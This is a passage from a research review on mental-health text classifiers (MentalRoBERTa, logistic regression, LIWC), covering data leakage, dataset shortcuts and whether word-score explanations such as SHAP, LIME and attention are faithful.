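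*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes an entry for the conversation task. The entry uses MentalRoBERTa, a RoBERTa model with additional pretraining on 13.6 million sentences from mental-health forums. MentalRoBERTa turns each post into 768 numbers, which the program averages over all of the person's posts so far. A smaller network computes the probability of depression from these averages, the number of posts and the number of words. In most runs, the program raises an alert only after three confident results in a row.

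Chiu's best run had an F1 of 0.73 on the 523 people in the test. Another run had an F1 of 0.72. It found 65% of the depressed people, typically after eight rounds of conversation, and 80% of its alerts were correct. Both F1 scores are far above SS3's 0.54 in 2017, but the people, the training data and the form of the task had all changed. All five of Chiu's runs used MentalRoBERTa, so they don't show how an additive classifier would have done on the same conversations.

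Part of the newer system's accuracy may come from how much people wrote rather than which words they used. In Chiu's training data, depressed people had written about 2.6 times as much text as the others at every stage, and the network receives the word count directly. In the 2017 test set, depressed people had posted less than the others, an average of 360 posts compared with 624. The difference in the amount of text therefore seems to come from how the organisers collected the data, and a list of word scores would not reveal that a classifier relied on it.

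Chiu also found nine people in the control group whom the system classified as depressed with high confidence. They wrote about depression with empathy, and their predicted probabilities alone did not distinguish them from people with a diagnosis.

### Readable features against MentalRoBERTa

Kerz and colleagues compared a recurrent network with a fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa on the same posts. MentalRoBERTa took the text itself as input, while the recurrent network took up to 498 numbers that people can interpret for each sentence, one sentence at a time. Of these numbers, 192 measure such things as sentence length, range of vocabulary and ease of reading, and 306 come from word lists for emotions and other topics.

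Four of the datasets came from SMHD, with one post per person. The fifth consisted of posts that crowd workers had labelled as stressed or not stressed. The two classes were about the same size, so guessing gives an F1 of about 50.

| Condition | F1, best model on readable features | F1, MentalRoBERTa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 58.6 | 64.7 | 6.2 |
| Anxiety | 64.8 | 70.5 | 5.7 |
| Bipolar disorder | 64.2 | 71.8 | 7.6 |
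| Depression | 62.9 | 70.1 | 7.2 |
| Stress | 70.8 | 81.6 | 10.8 |

The average gap is 7.5 points, which is large when neither model is far above chance. For ADHD, the model with readable features scored 8.6 points above chance and MentalRoBERTa scored 14.7 points above.

These gaps don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model, however. People can read the features, but a three-layer neural network combines them, and Kerz and colleagues had to use LIME to find out which groups of features mattered. They didn't test a fully transparent model of the same features, which might have done worse, or a bag-of-words classifier, which might have done better because the 498 numbers describe a text's style and the kinds of words in it but don't record its particular words.

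### How leakage inflates the best accuracy

Accuracy scores for both transparent and opaque classifiers are misleading if the test posts, or close copies of them, were also used in training. This problem, called leakage, often arises when researchers enlarge rare classes by adding altered copies of posts, for example with some words deleted or replaced by synonyms. If they then divide the collection at random, copies of the same post end up in both the training set and the test set. A classifier can then label a test post correctly because it resembles a training post, without having learned anything about the illness.

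Boulila and colleagues assembled a collection of 149,195 original posts and 113,081 altered copies. The copies raised the schizophrenia class from 500 posts to 35,000, an average of 69 copies per original. They randomly assigned 80% of the collection to the training set, and as a result every schizophrenia post in the test set had another version of the same post in the training set. Across all classes, this was true of 50.2% of the test posts.

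A standard duplicate search, which looks for similar wording, flagged 29.1% of the test posts, but 30.0% of the remaining posts still had a related post in the training set. The collection didn't record which post each copy came from, so Boulila and colleagues inferred each copy's source by finding the most similar original in the same class.

The remedy is to split the original posts first and make or keep copies only for the training set. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) follows this order for a collection of 274,150 posts. It removes identical posts, splits the rest, and only then balances the training classes, so the test set keeps its natural class proportions.

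Boulila and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 0.844 with such a clean split. They give no overall figure for the random split, so their study doesn't show how many points leakage would have added. They cite a re-analysis by Hammad and Rababah, who corrected the same kind of mistake and saw macro-F1 fall from about 0.96 to 0.67. That 29-point drop is several times as large as the gaps Kerz and colleagues measured. Someone who compared the inflated 0.96 with a transparent classifier's score on a clean split would greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent classifier.

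The merged collection had no author names or dates, so even a clean split may leave posts by the same person in both the training and test sets.

### Word scores and networks on clean data

Boulila and colleagues also trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values of words and word pairs, so their study is the closest to a direct comparison of an additive classifier with current BERT-family networks. The figures below are F1 scores on the clean test set. The single network, a MentalRoBERTa, is the one that did best on the validation posts, and the ensemble averages the probabilities of three networks.

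| Class | Test posts | Logistic regression | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 781 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| Depression | 2,432 | 0.574 | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 0.682 | 0.704 | 0.764 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 19,092 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.969 |
| Macro-F1 | 22,380 | 0.748 | 0.823 | 0.844 |

Logistic regression is 7.5 points behind the single network on average, but 17 points behind on depression and only 2 on suicidal thoughts. Depression posts share more vocabulary with suicidal posts than any other class does, so single words and word pairs are often not enough to separate the two. The networks also have trouble separating them, and the ensemble labelled 19% of the depression posts as suicidal.

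The comparison may not show logistic regression at its best. Boulila and colleagues trained twelve networks but only one form of logistic regression, and its result depended heavily on the altered copies in the training data. Without them, its macro-F1 was 0.489, and its F1 on schizophrenia was 0.06. The copies raised its macro-F1 by 26 points, over three times the gap between logistic regression and the single network. The study doesn't report the networks' results without the copies.

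Some of the networks' success comes from words that reveal the condition. In 45% of the test posts, the writer names a condition or uses a related word such as "antipsychotics". On the other posts, the ensemble's macro-F1 was 0.792 instead of 0.844. SMHD excludes such words, which helps explain why MentalRoBERTa did so much worse in Kerz and colleagues' experiments.

Pretraining on mental-health text made little difference. Averaged over three random starts, macro-F1 was 0.832 for MentalRoBERTa, 0.822 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.819 for MentalBERT, a BERT with similar additional pretraining. Ordinary RoBERTa's score alone varied from 0.799 to 0.835 between starts. Only Bio-ClinicalBERT, which was pretrained on hospital notes, scored consistently lower, averaging 0.803.

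Large language models had no clear lead over specialised networks in early tests. In *Mental-LLM* (2023), Xu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on several mental-health datasets. The fine-tuned models beat the best prompt for GPT-4 by 4.8% in balanced accuracy and performed about as well as the best specialised network. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's prompted models.

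### What an ensemble adds, and the words it depends on

The ensemble scored 2.1 points higher than the single network, but 71% of that gain came from the 75 schizophrenia posts. The average gain on the other three classes was 0.8 points. The ensemble is also harder to explain, because it has three networks instead of one.

Boulila and colleagues used word scores to find out where the gain comes from. They called a post "rescued" if the ensemble labelled it correctly although at least one of the three networks was wrong. For 98 rescued posts with exactly one wrong network, they proceeded in three steps:

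1. They computed word scores for each network with Integrated Gradients.
2. They picked the five words whose scores differed most between the two correct networks and the wrong one.
3. They deleted these words and ran all three networks again. For comparison, they also deleted five random words, or five words that all three networks had scored highly.

The table shows how often the ensemble's label stayed correct. The last column gives the same test for 282 posts that all three networks had labelled correctly. For those posts, the researchers picked the words on which the networks' scores varied most.

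| Words deleted | Rescued posts | Posts all three networks got right |
|---|---|---|
| Five random words | 88% | 98% |
| Five words all networks scored highly | 86% | 98% |
| Five words the networks scored differently | 42% | 81% |

Deleting the disputed words undid 58% of the rescues, while deleting random words undid 12%. In 52 of the 57 lost cases, the ensemble switched to the label the wrong network had predicted. The word scores had therefore identified words that the ensemble's decision depended on.

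The experiment doesn't prove that the disagreement about those words caused the rescues. As Boulila and colleagues acknowledge, the disputed words may simply have been the most informative ones in the post. It would have helped separate these explanations to delete the words that the two correct networks scored highest, whether or not the third network disagreed.

### Symptom questionnaires and new datasets

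A classifier in practical use has to classify text by people who were not in its dataset, so its accuracy on a different collection matters more than its accuracy on the original one. Boulila and colleagues tested their ensemble on 916 Reddit posts that other researchers had collected and labelled as depressed or suicidal. Its macro-F1 was 0.723, and its F1 for suicidal posts was 0.718, compared with 0.969 on the original test set. Part of that drop occurred because 85% of the original test posts were suicidal, and a high F1 is easier to reach on such a common class. Boulila and colleagues did not test logistic regression on the new posts.

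Restricting a classifier to medically relevant evidence can make it less dependent on the dataset it was trained on. In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), Nguyen, Yates and colleagues constrained models, to different degrees, to base their decisions on signs of the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a short questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. The symptoms include low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. The constrained models were competitive with an ordinary BERT classifier when trained and tested on the same dataset, and did substantially better than BERT when trained on one social-media dataset and tested on another.

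The restriction probably helps because it rules out clues specific to one collection, such as the topics of a particular forum. A readable model can still rely on such clues. SS3 is easier to follow than any of these networks, yet its hundred highest-valued words for depression included makeup and skincare brands, which may reflect who was in the sample more than the illness.

Two eRisk entries fit the idea that a symptom constraint is most useful when the test data differ from the training data. In 2025, the training set contained isolated posts but the test set contained whole conversations. According to Chiu, the best system that year used the BDI-II to select relevant posts. In 2026, both sets contained conversations, and Chiu found that filtering posts by BDI-II symptoms did not help. The evidence is weak because the 2025 system also used a different kind of network and training texts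 written by a language model.

The accuracy of a symptom-based classifier is also limited by its symptom detector. In the 2025 task of ranking sentences by symptom, on average 88% of the best system's top ten sentences were relevant. Its average precision, which also accounts for relevant sentences further down the list, was only 0.35. Such a system finds clear statements of a symptom but ranks many less obvious ones too low. If the detector is a neural network, a doctor still needs a post-hoc explanation to learn which words led it to detect a symptom such as poor sleep.

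## What word scores reveal on mental-health text

Doctors and counsellors who use a neural classifier need an explanation to see which words led to its label, and SHAP has become the usual method. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) covers 20 studies on detecting depression, mostly from health records and surveys, of which 70% used SHAP. Studies that combined SHAP with LIME reported higher F1 scores, and Trelles and colleagues suggest this is because more careful researchers tend to use both. The explanations themselves can't have raised the scores, because they are computed after training and don't change predictions.

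Studies of mental-health text often report good accuracy and highlight words that look clinically sensible. These explanations are plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the classifier made its predictions.

### A crisis line for young people

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 chat sessions from krisenchat, a German crisis line for young people. Three trained raters read the sessions and used a standard suicide-risk scale to sort them into three classes: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers specific methods, plans and attempts. In the classifier, a pretrained transformer, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each message into numbers, and a recurrent network then processes the messages in order.

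The classifier was right on 79% of the test sessions, compared with 61% for a network that used fixed word vectors. Its F1 was 0.98 on non-suicidal sessions but only 0.68 and 0.71 on the other two classes. Thomas and colleagues had replaced any control session that showed severe self-harm, which made the non-suicidal class easier to recognise. They also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the 79% may be too high. The 18-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy a transparent model would lose, because the weaker classifier was also a neural network. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they put less work into the weaker network and that phrases or TF-IDF values might have improved it.

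For suicidal thoughts, SHAP highlighted self-reference, negation, low self-esteem and isolation. For the advanced class, it also highlighted absolutist words and references to lethal methods and injuries. To protect privacy, Thomas and colleagues show the highlights only on invented chats. They consider the results validated because earlier research found similar signs of suicidal language, but they don't report testing the classifier with the highlighted words deleted. Some of this agreement also follows from the labels. Raters assigned a session to the advanced class if the person was considering a specific method, so an accurate classifier would be expected to pick up words for methods.

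In one invented chat, the German for "broke up" is misspelled ("sschluss gemacht") and receives a low score. Thomas and colleagues first describe this as robustness to typing errors, but in their limitations they cite the chat as evidence that the transformer does not fully capture misspelled language. They could have tested these explanations by correcting the spelling and running the classifier again. If the score rose, the misspelling had kept the network from detecting the break-up, which may be the reason for the crisis. If the score stayed low, the break-up probably has little effect on this prediction with either spelling.

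Thomas and colleagues also warn that a word has no fixed effect in a transformer, so its Shapley value in one chat may not apply to another. The same caution applies to their general list of risk features, which combines scores from single sessions.

### Reddit forums and Arabic tweets

In *Understanding mental health discourse on Reddit with transformers and explainability*, Sanchez Rodriguez, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT and MentalBERT to classify posts from forums about anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. Accuracy averaged 82%, and MentalBERT was slightly more accurate than BERT. LIME's word scores suggest that posts about bipolar disorder often mention unstable moods, and that posts about borderline personality disorder emphasise difficulty regulating emotions.

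Sanchez Rodriguez and colleagues call their models "subreddit-alignment classifiers", which test how well a post fits its forum, and say they are not diagnostic tools. Even perfectly faithful LIME scores would therefore identify only the words that distinguish one forum from another. Members of a forum may share a vocabulary because they have the same illness, or because they have read the same descriptions of it.

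Salehi, Raissi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets*, studied 3,079 tweets from Saudi Arabia, of which annotators had labelled 21% as depressed. Their main classifier was a random forest of 100 decision trees, using TF-IDF values for 1,500 words and word pairs. They chose it because a version of SHAP can compute exact Shapley values for trees. In cross-validation, the forest was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (81.2% against 79.6%), but logistic regression had a higher AUC (0.849 against 0.813) and found more of the depressed tweets (68% against 53%). Logistic regression is also easier to follow and gives exact word scores without SHAP, so they did not need a forest to get exact explanations.

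They defend the forest because it can give a word different effects in different tweets, as it did with the Arabic for "I want". But they found that the effects of the most influential words were largely independent of the other words in the tweet, and an additive classifier can represent such effects well. They did not test a transformer. The forest's test accuracy was 80%, barely above the 79% a program would get by labelling every tweet as not depressed.

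The top-scored words included expressions for lack of energy, distress and lethargy, which match recognised symptoms of depression. Salehi and colleagues also found that the two highest-scored words appeared in none of the 58 depressed tweets that the forest missed, and that "lethargy" appeared in 19% of its 67 false alarms. This is consistent with a classifier that relies heavily on these words, but deleting each word would have shown how much it changed the output.

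On a second collection of 10,000 tweets, half of them labelled depressed, AUC fell to 0.752 and the forest identified only 26% of the depressed tweets. Salehi and colleagues report that 16 of the 20 most influential words were the same as in the first collection. But they applied the same forest to both collections, so a large overlap was likely even if the words were poor signs of depression. Training a second forest on the new tweets would have been a stronger test. The word "depression" rose from twelfth place to first, and Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that such terms may reveal the label.

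### Attention and the words experts marked

*Hierarchical Attention Network for Explainable Depression Detection on Twitter* (Han, Mao and Cambria, 2022) describes an earlier attempt to combine accuracy with explanation by using attention. Its network classifies a person from up to 200 tweets. BERT turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and attention weights determine how much each tweet counts. A parallel part does the same for the metaphors in the tweets. The layers after BERT keep the tweets separate, so each weight belongs to one tweet, whereas a transformer's layers mix information from all its tokens.

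The network reached an F1 of 97.2%, compared with 91.2% for the best earlier system tested. To demonstrate explainability, the paper lists the tweets and metaphors that the network weighted most heavily for two depressed users. Both users' lists include the metaphor "level is importance", as in "greater risk", and the paper suggests that this way of thinking may make depression worse. Two examples can't support that claim, especially with none from the control group.

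Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *WellDunn*, compared attention with explanations from experts. They used posts from Reddit forums on depression and suicide in two tasks:

- In MultiWD, the classifier decides for each of 3,281 posts which of six areas of wellness it concerns: physical, intellectual, vocational, social, spiritual or emotional.
- In WellXplain, it assigns each of 3,092 posts to one of four broader areas. Experts had also marked the words that justified the label.

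On MultiWD, seven fine-tuned networks had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.94. The scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.71 with a different error formula, designed to let a network abstain when its confidence is low. On WellXplain, Mohammadi and colleagues checked the four tokens with the highest attention in each post against the experts' explanation. The overlap score is the share of posts where the two overlapped by at least half.

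| Network | F1, ordinary training | Overlap, ordinary training | Overlap, abstention training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| MentalBERT | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| PsychBERT | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| XLNet | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| ERNIE | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The fine-tuned language models LLaMA and MedAlpaca also had an overlap of zero, and their F1 scores were 0.65 and 0.63. GPT-4, given only a prompt and examples, reached an F1 score of at most 0.64. All of these models are now out of date.

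The overlap scores mean little, because by a rough calculation none of the networks did much better than chance. The posts average 112 words and the experts' explanations about 25. If "half" means two of the four tokens, four words picked at random would match in about 22% of posts. RoBERTa did far worse than that, despite having the highest F1.

Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that the networks may be "right for the wrong reasons". They know that researchers dispute whether attention explains predictions, but argue that expert explanations provide a way to check. Yet comparing attention with expert explanations only tests whether it gives a plausible explanation, and a word with a low attention weight can still affect the label. We therefore can't tell from RoBERTa's score of 0.00 whether the model used the words the experts marked. Deleting those words and checking whether the label changed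 would have been a better test. The results do show that a clinician who saw only the top-attention tokens would get a poor explanation from any of these networks.

A network can also learn to quote the passages an expert would mark. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, trained models to detect depressive symptoms and quote the evidence, such as "I absolutely hate myself". They judged the quotes by overlap with marked passages and by experts' assessments, both of which measure plausibility. In one version, one model classifies the post and a second explains the label. The second could quote a suitable passage even if the first had relied on something else.

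### Word categories with readable names

Some researchers score named categories of words instead of single words. The LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) dictionary assigns words to categories such as sadness, self-reference and death, and a program calculates the share of a person's words in each. In *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media* (2026), SHAP gave high scores to the death and sadness categories. The paper takes this as a sign that the classifier's decisions align with psychologically relevant indicators.

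In July 2026, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, tested whether such categories improve predictions. They used five English and Chinese collections of recorded speech, with between 52 and 275 people in each. Their classifiers started with numbers that pretrained networks had computed from the recordings and, in one of the two main set-ups, from the transcripts. Yeh and colleagues then added one of four versions of the LIWC values:

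1. The intact version gave each person their own values.
2. The rotated version mixed the categories into new numbers without names, while keeping nearly all the information.
3. The shuffled version gave each person a real set of values that belonged to someone else.
4. The random version drew the value for each category separately from those in the training data.

If LIWC adds information about the person, the intact version should beat the shuffled and random ones, as well as a classifier without LIWC. The table shows its average lead in macro-F1 points:

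| Numbers the classifier already had | Lead over no LIWC | Over rotated | Over shuffled | Over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From speech and transcripts | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| From a speech network trained to reflect meaning | −0.8 | +2.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only five collections, no result could have reached the usual 5% level. Yeh and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on the numbers from the transcripts. The real numbers did 8.2 points better than shuffled ones, so the procedure can detect a large contribution.

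The rotated version shows why a readable name is weak evidence. Suppose a classifier adds 3 × sadness and 1 × self-reference. Replacing the two categories with their sum and their difference, weighted 2 and 1, leaves every prediction the same, because 2 × (sadness + self-reference) + 1 × (sadness − self-reference) equals 3 × sadness + 1 × self-reference. Yet only the first version seems to describe a psychological process. Training details can cause small differences between the intact and rotated versions, and Yeh and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as a test of what the categories mean.

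The category names can also be wrong for a particular text. LIWC ignores negation, so "not sad" counts towards sadness. A high SHAP value for that category may describe the classifier correctly even though the writer wasn't sad.

LIWC categories can be useful for prediction on their own. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 1,108 recorded visits to primary-care doctors, using a questionnaire to define depression. Logistic regression on LIWC categories had an AUC of 0.742, close to the 0.774 of GPT-OSS, a large language model. The categories may add little in the experiments by Yeh and colleagues because the pretrained networks had already captured much of the same information.

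### How word scores expose shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the labels in a dataset but isn't what the classifier is supposed to detect. The names of diagnoses are one example. In the Twitter data that Han and colleagues used, the depressed users had all announced a diagnosis of depression, and the control users had never posted a word containing "depress", so any word containing "depress" identified a depressed user with certainty. When the researchers removed the announcements and words such as "anxiety" and "disorder", F1 on the validation set fell from 0.973 to 0.928.

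Names of medicines can also reveal a diagnosis, because people who take an antipsychotic usually have one already. Forum jargon can reveal where someone posted. Such words often appear in a list of the highest-scored words across a whole dataset. Researchers can then remove those clues, retrain the classifier and measure how much accuracy it loses.

Word scores for individual misclassified posts can also help. *MentalRoBERTa-Caps* (2025) reports that LIME highlighted phrases such as "kill myself" in posts that a network had classified correctly, and irrelevant words such as "Disneyland" in some posts that it had misclassified.

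Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, documented a less obvious shortcut in a widely used set of interviews. A virtual interviewer called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, asks questions from a fixed list of 191 prompts. The researchers trained some networks on the participants' answers alone and others on Ellie's questions alone. The table gives F1 scores on 35 interviews:

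| Network | Answers only | Questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer (a transformer) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The networks detected depression better when given none of the participants' words. Combining the two graph networks raised F1 to 0.90, the best text-only result on this dataset at the time.

The graph network's word scores helped to explain why. The network computes a probability of "depressed" for every word as well as for every interview, so Burdisso and colleagues could plot where the words that indicated depression were. These words were spread throughout the answers, but most of those in the questions fell in one stretch after the halfway point, where Ellie asks about past mental-health problems. In one interview, the network relied on just four questions, including "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". Ellie asks such follow-up questions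 when a participant has already reported a diagnosis or treatment.

Burdisso and colleagues then tested this explanation by training Longformer on only half of each interview. F1 stayed at 0.84 with the questions from the second half but fell to 0.60 with those from the first half.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in Italian interviews, where Longformer scored 0.98 with the questions and 0.79 with the answers. On a separate test set from Ellie's interviews, however, Longformer did better with the answers, scoring 0.68 against 0.53 with the questions.

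A list of top words alone might not have exposed this shortcut, because "therapy" looks like sensible evidence of depression until the reader learns that the interviewer said it.

### Three readings of a highlighted word

Readers can take a highlighted word as a fact about the classifier, the dataset or the illness, and each reading needs different evidence. The table uses "therapy" in Ellie's questions as an example:

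| Reading | What it would mean | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The word changes the network's output | Delete or replace the word and run the network again |
| Dataset | Ellie says the word more often to people labelled as depressed | Count the word in both groups and find out how the texts and labels arose |
| Illness | Depression affects how people use the word | Compare people with and without an independent diagnosis in several settings |

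The word scores and the test with half interviews support the first two readings. The third makes no sense here, because the participants didn't choose the word.

The readings are harder to separate when the highlighted word matches a known symptom. In the Arabic tweets, expressions for lack of energy, a real symptom of depression, had a strong effect on the forest and were common in tweets labelled as depressed. But the annotators assigned the labels by reading the tweets, and they may have labelled a tweet as depressed because its author complained of having no energy. In that case, the scores would show which words the annotators relied on. The scores therefore can't confirm that people with depression write this way.

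Self-reference is a similar case. SHAP highlighted it in the crisis-line chats, and earlier studies had linked words such as "I" to depression and suicidal thoughts. But Yeh and colleagues found no stable difference in self-reference between people with and without depression across their five collections. They suggest that interviews and consultations may influence how much people talk about themselves. For example, someone answering a doctor's questions will often say "I" whether or not they have depression.
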